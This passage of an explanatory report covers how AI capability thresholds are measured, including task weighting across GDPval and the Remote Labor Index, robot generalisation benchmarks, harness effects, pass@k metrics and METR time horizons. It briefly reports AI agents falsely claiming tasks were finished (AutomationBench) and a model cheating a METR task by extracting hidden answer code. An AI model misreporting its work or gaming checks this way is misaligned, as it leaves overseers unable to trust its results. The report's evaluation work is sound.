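| Draft a contract | 6 | 5 | 30 | $200 | $6,000 |
| Total | 400 | | 200 | | $10,000 |

The firm is considering two AI assistants. One can do everything except make videos, and the other can do everything except draft contracts.

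| Weighting | Assistant that can't make videos | Assistant that can't draft contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Requests | 99% | 98.5% |
| Working time | 60% | 85% |
| Economic value | 84% | 40% |

Both assistants reach 80% if we count each task equally or weight tasks by number of requests. If we weight tasks by working time, only the assistant that drafts no contracts reaches 80%. If we weight them by economic value, only the one that makes no videos does.

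Weighting tasks by working time or economic value has the advantage that splitting a task doesn't change its total weight, because the hours and dollars of the parts add up to those of the whole. Working time suits a manager who wants to know how much of the day the software could free up. Economic value is closer to what an economist needs, but it makes an hour of a lawyer's work count ten times as much as an hour spent on email. Weighting by requests is closest to what a typical user experiences, but it is the easiest to inflate because people learn what a system is good at and stop asking for the rest, as Anthropic warned about its own usage data.

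### Task shares in a model of AI progress

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of these tasks to being able to readily automate all of them.

"Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made this a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing the task. Whether a task counts therefore depends on prices and chip supply as well as on what the AI can do.

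Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, instead of using a task list. The definition includes the mental side of a plumber's work but not the manual side. Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". AI could reach 5% through a single success such as automated driving, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

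Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to perform 20% of them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the model's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median rises to 4.3 years if the tasks come only from software and hardware research, probably because research may be easier to automate in the model, so AI reaches the 20% threshold sooner and the measured period starts earlier.

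Nobody has measured where AI stands on this scale. In 2023 Davidson put it below 1%, based on estimates of the AI market's size, and acknowledged that the share would be hard to measure. The percentages work well enough in a model, but a tester can't check them against a list of results.

### GDPval

OpenAI built such a list for office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, and in each sector looked for the five mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total. To decide what was digital, they had GPT-4o classify every task that O*NET lists for an occupation. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

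Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation.

Economic value determines which occupations are included, but the headline score doesn't weight them by it. Each occupation supplies five tasks, regardless of its total wage bill. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated a dollar value for every task, so they could calculate a score weighted by value too.

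The list leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The tasks also come with all the context, which a real employee often has to find out. A high score therefore doesn't show that an AI could do the whole job. In an occupation that only just qualified, an AI that did every digital task would cover only about 60% of the job.

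At launch, the best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro held the top score by February 2026, at 74%. Developers have released several stronger models since, so that score probably understates what current systems can do.

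The 74% is a pooled rate, so it doesn't show how success rates vary across occupations. With that average, anywhere from none to 40 of the 44 occupations could have a success rate of 80% or more.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects, and its scores are much lower. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace. They removed categories that need physical work (such as local photography), take time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking) or are hard for evaluators to judge in a web browser (such as back-end programming), which left 43. They bought past projects from freelancers and, after several rounds of checking, kept 240 projects in 23 categories. The index also lacks work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team.

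Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Brand and Burnham think the list of tasks leans so heavily towards design, video and other multimedia work because evaluators need to judge the results on a screen.

The headline score counts every project equally, but Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the human freelancers charged for the projects that each AI completed. The full set of projects was worth $143,991.

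| AI agent at launch | Share of projects | Share of dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Every agent does worse by value than by count, so they mostly completed cheaper projects. The choice of weights also reverses the order of two models. Grok 4 is ahead of GPT-5 by count but behind it by value, though five successes against four are little evidence of which model was better.

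Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, on the July update, reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the rise comes from a better test setup. Each AI now gets up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticises its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50.

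The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% that same month. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that score covers only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Leaving those projects out of the average gave them a weight of zero, which may have raised the score by up to 1.5 points.

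Weighting tasks by working time would probably change the 2026 scores very little. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer, and if anything rose slightly. AI still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finishes others that take humans a long time in minutes.

The same model can score very differently on two reasonable lists of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks are meant to represent economically valuable digital work, and in both, humans judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The weights explain only part of the difference. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval tasks, and many need design software that the model's test setup handled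 poorly. Still, a company that had promised to act once its AI could do 70% of digital work would have had to act if it used GDPval, but would have been far below the threshold if it used the Remote Labor Index.

### Should the list be frozen?

Any list of tasks describes the economy at one date, and AI is changing what people pay for. According to 虎嗅网's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), the data firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing fell by 32% and translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, but Upwork has said that AI is hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, which puts much of that list in the part of the market under the most pressure.

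New kinds of work are also appearing. OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

The case for freezing the list is that a changing one can hide progress. Suppose AI learns to do half of all work by value, and the price of that half then falls by 90%. For every $100 people used to spend, the automated half now costs $5 and the rest still costs $50. AI covers 50% of the work by the old weights, but only 9% at the new prices. Davidson expects a shift in this direction, because the tasks that AI automates will take up a smaller share of total spending. A list of only the work people still get paid for would hide even more progress, because every task would drop off soon after AI mastered it.

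Fixed weights avoid this, but someone has to choose which year's values to use. Davidson's report uses values from 2020, while a forum post on the same model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses values from 2022. Mazeika and colleagues similarly track how much AI lowers the cost of their original bundle of projects, as a price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods.

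Frozen task lists become outdated, though. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has already passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Developers can also train their systems for a list once they know what is on it, which is one reason 230 of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects are private. And if AI takes over more of the execution, as Brand and Burnham expect, people will spend more time planning, delegating and checking, which neither benchmark tests much.

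Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to think an old task list stays informative even as jobs change. A calculator could replace people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that did all of today's remote work would probably have general skills that carry over to new jobs. This is plausible for a system that does nearly everything on the list, provided its developers didn't tailor it to the list. The argument is much weaker for a system that does 80% of it, because the new work might resemble the 20% it can't do.

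A system's margin above the threshold shows how much the tasks or their weights can change before the verdict does. With an 80% threshold and equally weighted tasks, a system that does 95 of 100 tasks falls below the threshold when people add 19 that it can't do. A system that does 82 falls below when they add three, though neither system has lost any ability.

If meeting a threshold obliges someone to act, it is safer to freeze the task list and its weights until a date announced in advance, so that nobody can change what counts as meeting the threshold as a system approaches it. Meanwhile, testers can score the same system on a fresh sample of current work. If its score on the frozen list rises well above its score on the new sample, either the developers have trained for the frozen list or the newer work is harder for AI.

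## What counts as a different setting?

A test needs a clear definition of a new setting as well as a fixed task list, because Wang's formula doesn't specify to whom the home must be "unfamiliar" or how much it must differ from homes the robot has already encountered. One tester might count a kitchen as a new setting after moving the kettle, while another might require a different house in a different country.

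### Unfamiliar to whom?

A home can be new to the individual robot, to the data used to train it, or to the company that built it.

The first condition is very weak. A robot fresh from the factory has never been in any home, but its maker may have used another unit to record thousands of demonstrations in the kitchen where it is tested. Requiring the home to be new to the training data rules this out. Even then, a developer could test twenty versions of its software in that home and release the one that did best there, so the home would still have influenced the product.

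If the home must be new to the developer, nobody at the company may see it, or any results from it, before the test. This is closest to a customer's situation, since a customer's home is usually new in all three ways. It is also expensive, because each home can be used only once. After the developer has studied the failures there, the home is no longer new to the developer.

Published robot scores don't always use the same definition of a different setting. ASPIRE is a system in which a language model writes programs to control a robot. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASPIRE's developers had refined those programs on the altered test tasks themselves. When Yoo and colleagues reran ASPIRE with refinement only on the original scenes, it succeeded in 52% of attempts on the altered ones.

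Help given during the test matters too. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model entirely in simulation. It then succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that was not in its training data, but the prompt described the robot and its cameras. On harder jobs, such as choosing a chemical to test whether a solution was alkaline, the model succeeded only after it was given a detailed description of the robot and the task. Wang's formula allows spoken or written instructions, so a tester would have to decide whether a page of notes about the house counts as an instruction.

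### What can change from one setting to the next

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify changes by their effect on a robot's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the robot's cameras see something different at the start, semantic if the instruction is different, and behavioural if the best movements are different. For the task "put carrot on plate", repainting the table is a visual change, and calling the carrot "the orange object" is a semantic one. Swapping in a heavier carrot that looks the same is a behavioural change, and moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural. The three labels have seven possible combinations, within which Gao and colleagues list 22 narrower kinds of change.

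Some of the 22 change the task rather than the setting. If the tester asks for the knife instead of the carrot, or asks the robot to rotate a bottle instead of picking it up, the result belongs in another row of the grid. The list also omits the presence of people, which matters a lot in a home.

Each thing that the tester holds fixed narrows the claim:

| What can vary | Narrow claim | Wide claim |
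|---|---|---|
| Layout | Objects start where they did in training | Objects start wherever the household left them |
| Objects | The tester brings a standard set of crockery | The robot handles whatever is in the cupboards |
| Lighting | All the lamps are on | The room may be dim or full of glare |
| Wording | The user picks from a list of commands | The user can phrase the request in any way |
| Robot body | One model of robot | Any robot that runs the software |
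| Tools | The tester supplies the sponge and broom | The robot uses the household's own |
| People | The home is empty | Adults, children and pets move about |

The robot's body is a borderline case. A company that sells one robot can treat the body as a fixed part of the system. A company that sells control software for many robots is making a wider claim, so it has to include different bodies among its settings.

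Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with others. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials of robot models on four base tasks and 55 altered versions. The models generally did better with purely visual changes, except for moved cameras, than with changes that required new movements. Across models, scores on kinds of change from different categories had an average correlation of only 0.02. This estimate is rough because it covers few models, but it is a good reason not to treat success under different lighting as evidence of success with different furniture.

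### Small changes in a simulated kitchen

The best evidence on small changes comes from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. Many of the systems tested on it are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They often score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these scores are less impressive than they sound because the test tasks use the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts a person can hardly see.

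*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the scenes in seven ways, one at a time. The table gives the percentage success rates of three of the ten models it tested.

| Model | Original | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
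| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

If a tester treats each kind of change as one setting and requires an average success rate of 80% in each, OpenVLA-OFT passes in three of seven settings, or 43%. That share rises to 100% if the tester varies only the lighting and the background, and falls to 0% if the tester varies only the camera and the arm's starting pose.

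OpenVLA-OFT's score for reworded instructions is misleading. Rewording had little effect largely because the model was ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the model's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero because the model usually carried on with the original task.

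Testing one change at a time also overstates how well a robot would do in a new home, where nearly everything changes at once. If one change leaves 60% of the original successes and another leaves 80%, both together would leave 48% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success than if the effects were independent.

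The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark is not a representative sample of scenes either. The LIBERO-Plus team generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most of the models solved, balanced the rest across kinds of change, and kept 10,030. OpenVLA-OFT's average fell from about 73% on the full set to 69.6% on the final one. Scores on the benchmark are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a robot would succeed in ordinary scenes, because the tasks were deliberately selected to be difficult.

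Zhou and colleagues found even larger drops in LIBERO-PRO. Models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark scored zero after some changes of position or task. Moving an object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units of length reduced the scores of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. One robot arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed, and closed its gripper anyway.

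### What newer systems do on the same tests

The best models on LIBERO-Plus no longer typically show the collapse that Fei and colleagues documented in 2025. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus for a model adapted only to the original tasks. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus under a similar restriction, with about 84% success even for altered cameras and starting poses, which remain among the hardest changes.

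Yoo and colleagues' method reached 90.5% on LIBERO-Plus and 76.9% on LIBERO-PRO. One AI agent writes a program to control the robot, and a second reads the program and builds scenes intended to make it fail. The second agent had no access to the test scenes, but it had tools for changing things like camera views and object positions. The test scenes were therefore new, but they involved many of the same kinds of change as the scenes the second agent built.

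Fei and colleagues had earlier retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees. The new training data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

A model can still pass one of these tests and fail another. π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 96.9% on LIBERO, 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus and 53.3% on LIBERO-PRO, according to results that Tang and colleagues compiled. LIBERO-Plus mostly alters what the cameras see, while LIBERO-PRO also alters what the robot has to do. On LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 succeeds 20.8% of the time when the objects' positions are swapped and 0.75% of the time when it is given a new task in a familiar scene. The model that Tang and colleagues trained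 to reason before each movement scores 57.4% on those new tasks. In the grid, though, a new task in a familiar scene adds a row rather than a column. Part of π0.5's low average on LIBERO-PRO therefore comes from failing to cover tasks, even though people usually cite the benchmark as evidence about unfamiliar settings.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as an object moving or a camera failing. It tests 17 models under 22 changes made before the task starts and 20 made during it. The best average was 71.2% for the first group and 81.8% for the second. One of the 22, a change to how the arm carries out its commands, reduced 15 of the 17 models to 5% or less, while the other two still scored above 70%. How much that change counts depends on the setting distribution. It would matter little for a well-maintained factory arm and perhaps a lot for a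 cheap household robot after two years of use.

The size of a change matters as well as its kind, so a claim about "different camera positions" needs to state how large the differences are. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests changes at three levels of severity. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model succeeded 63%, 46% and 29% of the time as the camera shift grew. With distracting objects, its success rose from 72% to 81.5%, so larger changes don't always make a task harder.

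### How many homes does a robot have to learn from?

Simulated tables are very different from real homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the American company's announcement of the model, describes a more direct experiment. The researchers trained versions of π0.5 on data from different numbers of environments and tested them in environments that were not in the data. For comparison, they trained another model on data that also included the test environments. The difference in performance shows how much worse a model does when the environment is unfamiliar.

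Success rose steadily with the number of training environments. After training in about 100, the model did nearly as well in the new places as the one trained there. This is encouraging for anyone aiming at Wang's threshold, because collecting data in 100 homes is manageable.

However, the figure counts only the environments in the mobile-robot data, which amounts to about 400 hours. In the accompanying paper, *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues report that 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources. These included data from stationary robots in many other homes, so the π0.5 model had learned from far more than 100 places.

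Closing the gap also doesn't guarantee a high success rate. If a model still drops plates in a kitchen it trained in, a model that performs equally well in a new kitchen will drop plates too. The experiment varied only the place, but a household can be unfamiliar in other ways, such as by containing new kinds of objects. In a separate test, Physical Intelligence removed web images and text from the training data. Success in the familiar condition barely changed, from 83% to 82%, but success with unfamiliar kinds of objects fell from 94% to 74%. Handling more kinds of objects may therefore require different data from handling more homes.

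### Drawing a boundary around the claim

Nobody expects a robot to work in every possible home. Automated driving has a standard way of stating such limits, called an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. Under SAE International's J3016 standard, these conditions can include restrictions on geography, weather, time of day and type of road. For example, a robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city when it isn't snowing.

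A household robot could have a domain too, such as single-floor homes with no pets and doorways at least 80 centimetres wide. The maker would then claim that the robot can do 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar homes *within the domain*. This is more honest than an unqualified claim, and a customer can check whether her home is in the domain.

It also lets the maker remove difficult homes from the count. In the five-home example at the start, excluding small, cluttered flats would remove home E and raise the share of homes passed from 80% to 100%, with no change in the robot. Readers need both the share within the domain and the share of all homes, and the maker should set the domain, like the task list, before testing. An outsider should also be able to verify the conditions. "No pets" is easy to check, but a condition like "reasonably tidy" would let the maker excuse almost any failure by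 saying the home was too untidy.

### Software has settings too

For a language model, a different setting can mean a different harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. The harness can make a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the AI has to work out by playing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results that the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, published in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Under an 80% requirement, it would pass only with the adapted harness.

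The previous model had a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. It also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000, so the higher score didn't come from spending more.

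The choice of harness can change which model is ahead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that those two features tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that the new score was 38.3%, above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had been well ahead. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer and not developed for the test. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

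ARC Prize's official leaderboard tries to discount gains from help designed for the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that people can raise a score by writing their own strategies into the harness, without improving the model at anything else. Memory features that work on any long task are different, because a customer would have them too.

Whether 100% or 70.3% is the right figure depends on whether the harness belongs to the system or to the setting, as with the robot's body. The 100% figure is right for the product OpenAI sells with those features switched on, while 70.3% is more informative for a company planning to run the model in its own software with only basic notes for memory. Someone who claims that a model works "in 80% of software environments" should test it in several harnesses, because neither figure alone can support that claim.

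### Beds that aren't there

Some cells of the grid pair a task with a setting where it can't be done. For example, a robot can't make the bed in a home that has no bed. The tester can count such a cell as a failure or leave it out.

Suppose two chores on a list of ten are impossible in a flat because it lacks the things they require, and the robot does seven of the other eight. It scores 70% if the impossible chores count as failures and 87.5% if they are excluded, so the flat meets an 80% requirement only if they are excluded. In a home where three chores are impossible, counting them as failures limits every robot to 70%. If more than a fifth of homes are like that, no robot could meet 80/80 under this rule on the setting-first reading.

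Leaving impossible cells out is therefore usually better, but it has two side effects. A flat where only two chores are possible counts as a full success if the robot does both, so a developer could improve its results by choosing sparse homes. The tester can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of possible chores per home. Also, on the task-first reading, there is very little evidence about chores that need rare equipment. If only three of ten homes have a dishwasher, the robot must succeed in all three, because two out of three is below 80%.

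The tester also needs a rule for which tasks to leave out as impossible. A reasonable one is to leave out only those that a competent person could not do with the things in the home. A wheeled robot can't fetch laundry from upstairs, but a person could, so this should count as a failure unless the maker has limited its claim to single-floor homes.

Robotics researchers mostly remove impossible combinations before they calculate a score. Gao and colleagues note that some kinds of change don't make sense for some tasks, and Zhou and colleagues avoid infeasible tests by not combining changes of task with other changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies 42 changes to 40 tasks, which would give 1,680 combinations, and keeps the 1,648 that passed human checks. Counting the 32 missing combinations as failures would lower an average score by at most two percentage points, but the effect would be larger for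 dishwasher tasks in real homes, because far more than 2% of homes lack a dishwasher.

Impossible requests can still be useful as a separate test, because they reveal failures that a score for possible tasks would miss. For example, the arm tried to grasp salad dressing that was no longer there. A good household robot would have told its owner that the dressing was missing.

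## When does a single task count as done?

After setting aside the impossible cells, the tester must decide whether each remaining cell passes. This requires a standard for a single attempt, such as whether a bed counts as made if the duvet is crooked, and a pass mark, which is the percentage of attempts that must meet that standard. The pass mark is a third percentage, missing from "80% of tasks in 80% of settings".

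### One success in five, or five out of five?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts to load the dishwasher, and the attempts are independent. If it tries five times, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.2⁵) and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (0.8⁵).

Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the probability of k successes in k attempts pass^k. For a success rate of p per attempt:

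- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

If a tester requires "80%" without naming the measure, the success rate a robot needs could vary widely. A robot that succeeds in 28% of attempts has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but it would need a success rate of about 96% to have an 80% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5).

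In the five-home example, the robot covered 16 of the 25 cells with a pass mark of eight out of ten. It succeeded at least once in every cell, but all ten times in only three.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure when failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success. A programmer can ask for five versions of a program, run automatic tests on each and keep one that works. Pass@k is less suitable for a robot that drops the plates one time in five, because another attempt won't restore the broken ones.

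An AI's own report is a poor way to tell whether it completed a task. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers a test of office workflows that run across several apps. In one analysis, the agent said it had finished when it hadn't in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% by Google's Gemini.

Both formulas apply to one task at a time. A system that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails the rest also has an average success rate of 80%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 over the whole list are both 80%, because repeating a task never changes the result. The tester therefore has to calculate pass@5 or pass^5 for each task before averaging.

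### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, builds the success rate into its best-known measure, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

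METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it makes the estimate. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

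log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log H − log t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the AI's predicted success rate, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5. The model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5. If we extrapolate to 99%, the horizon falls to about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

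Horizons have grown quickly since then. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that by early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so newer models probably also have a wide gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

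A 50% horizon also doesn't specify whether the model can do half the tasks of that length or has an even chance at each one. METR says it's somewhere in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance at each task in that last third, its pass@5 would be about 66% and its pass^5 about 34%. With an even chance at every task, those figures would be 97% and 3%. Two models can therefore have the same horizon even if one reliably completes a third of the tasks and the other can't reliably complete any.

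Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the flat region, where a small change in success rates could change the estimate a lot. The extrapolation to half a minute is even less reliable, because it crosses that whole region.

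A model can also pass the automatic check without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. These runs should count as failures in a coverage claim, because a customer's work has no hidden answer to extract.

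METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and an automatic score. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements for work related to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

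Horizons based on companies' own work seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. But these estimates come from the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, not from METR runs. The tasks, the standard of success and the setting also all differ, so the comparison can't show which of them shortens the horizon.

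### How good does the result have to be?

Changing the standard for judging a single attempt can move a score as much as changing the pass mark. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET. On tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

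Those figures use a "minimally sufficient" standard. Workers rated the output from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant they could use it without edits (Fortune, 2026). When the standard was a 9, or "superior", the chance of success never exceeded 50%. Mertens and colleagues project that leading models will reach 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue, but only at the minimally sufficient standard. An employer who needs superior work can't use that projection to estimate when AI will reach 80%.

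Software has a similar problem, because nobody may want to maintain code that works. SWE-bench Verified gives AI models real issues from open-source projects and uses automatic tests to judge their fixes. According to the same summary that gives Opus 4.6's horizon, maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They cited code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. If that share held for a model that scored 80%, maintainers would accept its changes for only 40% of the issues. But maintainers reject some human work too, so these figures don't measure how far the model falls short of people.

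Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems during training. If 10% of the tasks had tests that rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score 90%, and a model could score higher only by matching the tests' unstated requirements through luck or memory.

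Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, set a standard closer to the maintainers' own. Their benchmark, from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the change, meaning accept it into the project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each change is run against tests the AI can't see and graded on a rubric written by maintainers, which covers whether the code behaves correctly, breaks anything that worked before, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

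Cognition kept the maintainer's decision as the standard in FrontierCode 2.0, which it launched in October 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 a month later, it reported a score of 49.1% for the model, the best in its comparison. Such a score is a better guide to usable work than one from tests alone, though it also depends on how strict the maintainers were when they wrote their rubrics.

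### Partial credit

A tester who uses a rubric must also decide how to count a task when the system meets only some of the criteria. Zapier counts a workflow as complete only if the result passes every check. It also records the share of checks passed, but only to diagnose problems. The two scores can differ widely, just as a robot can usually manage each step of a chore and still often fail the whole sequence.

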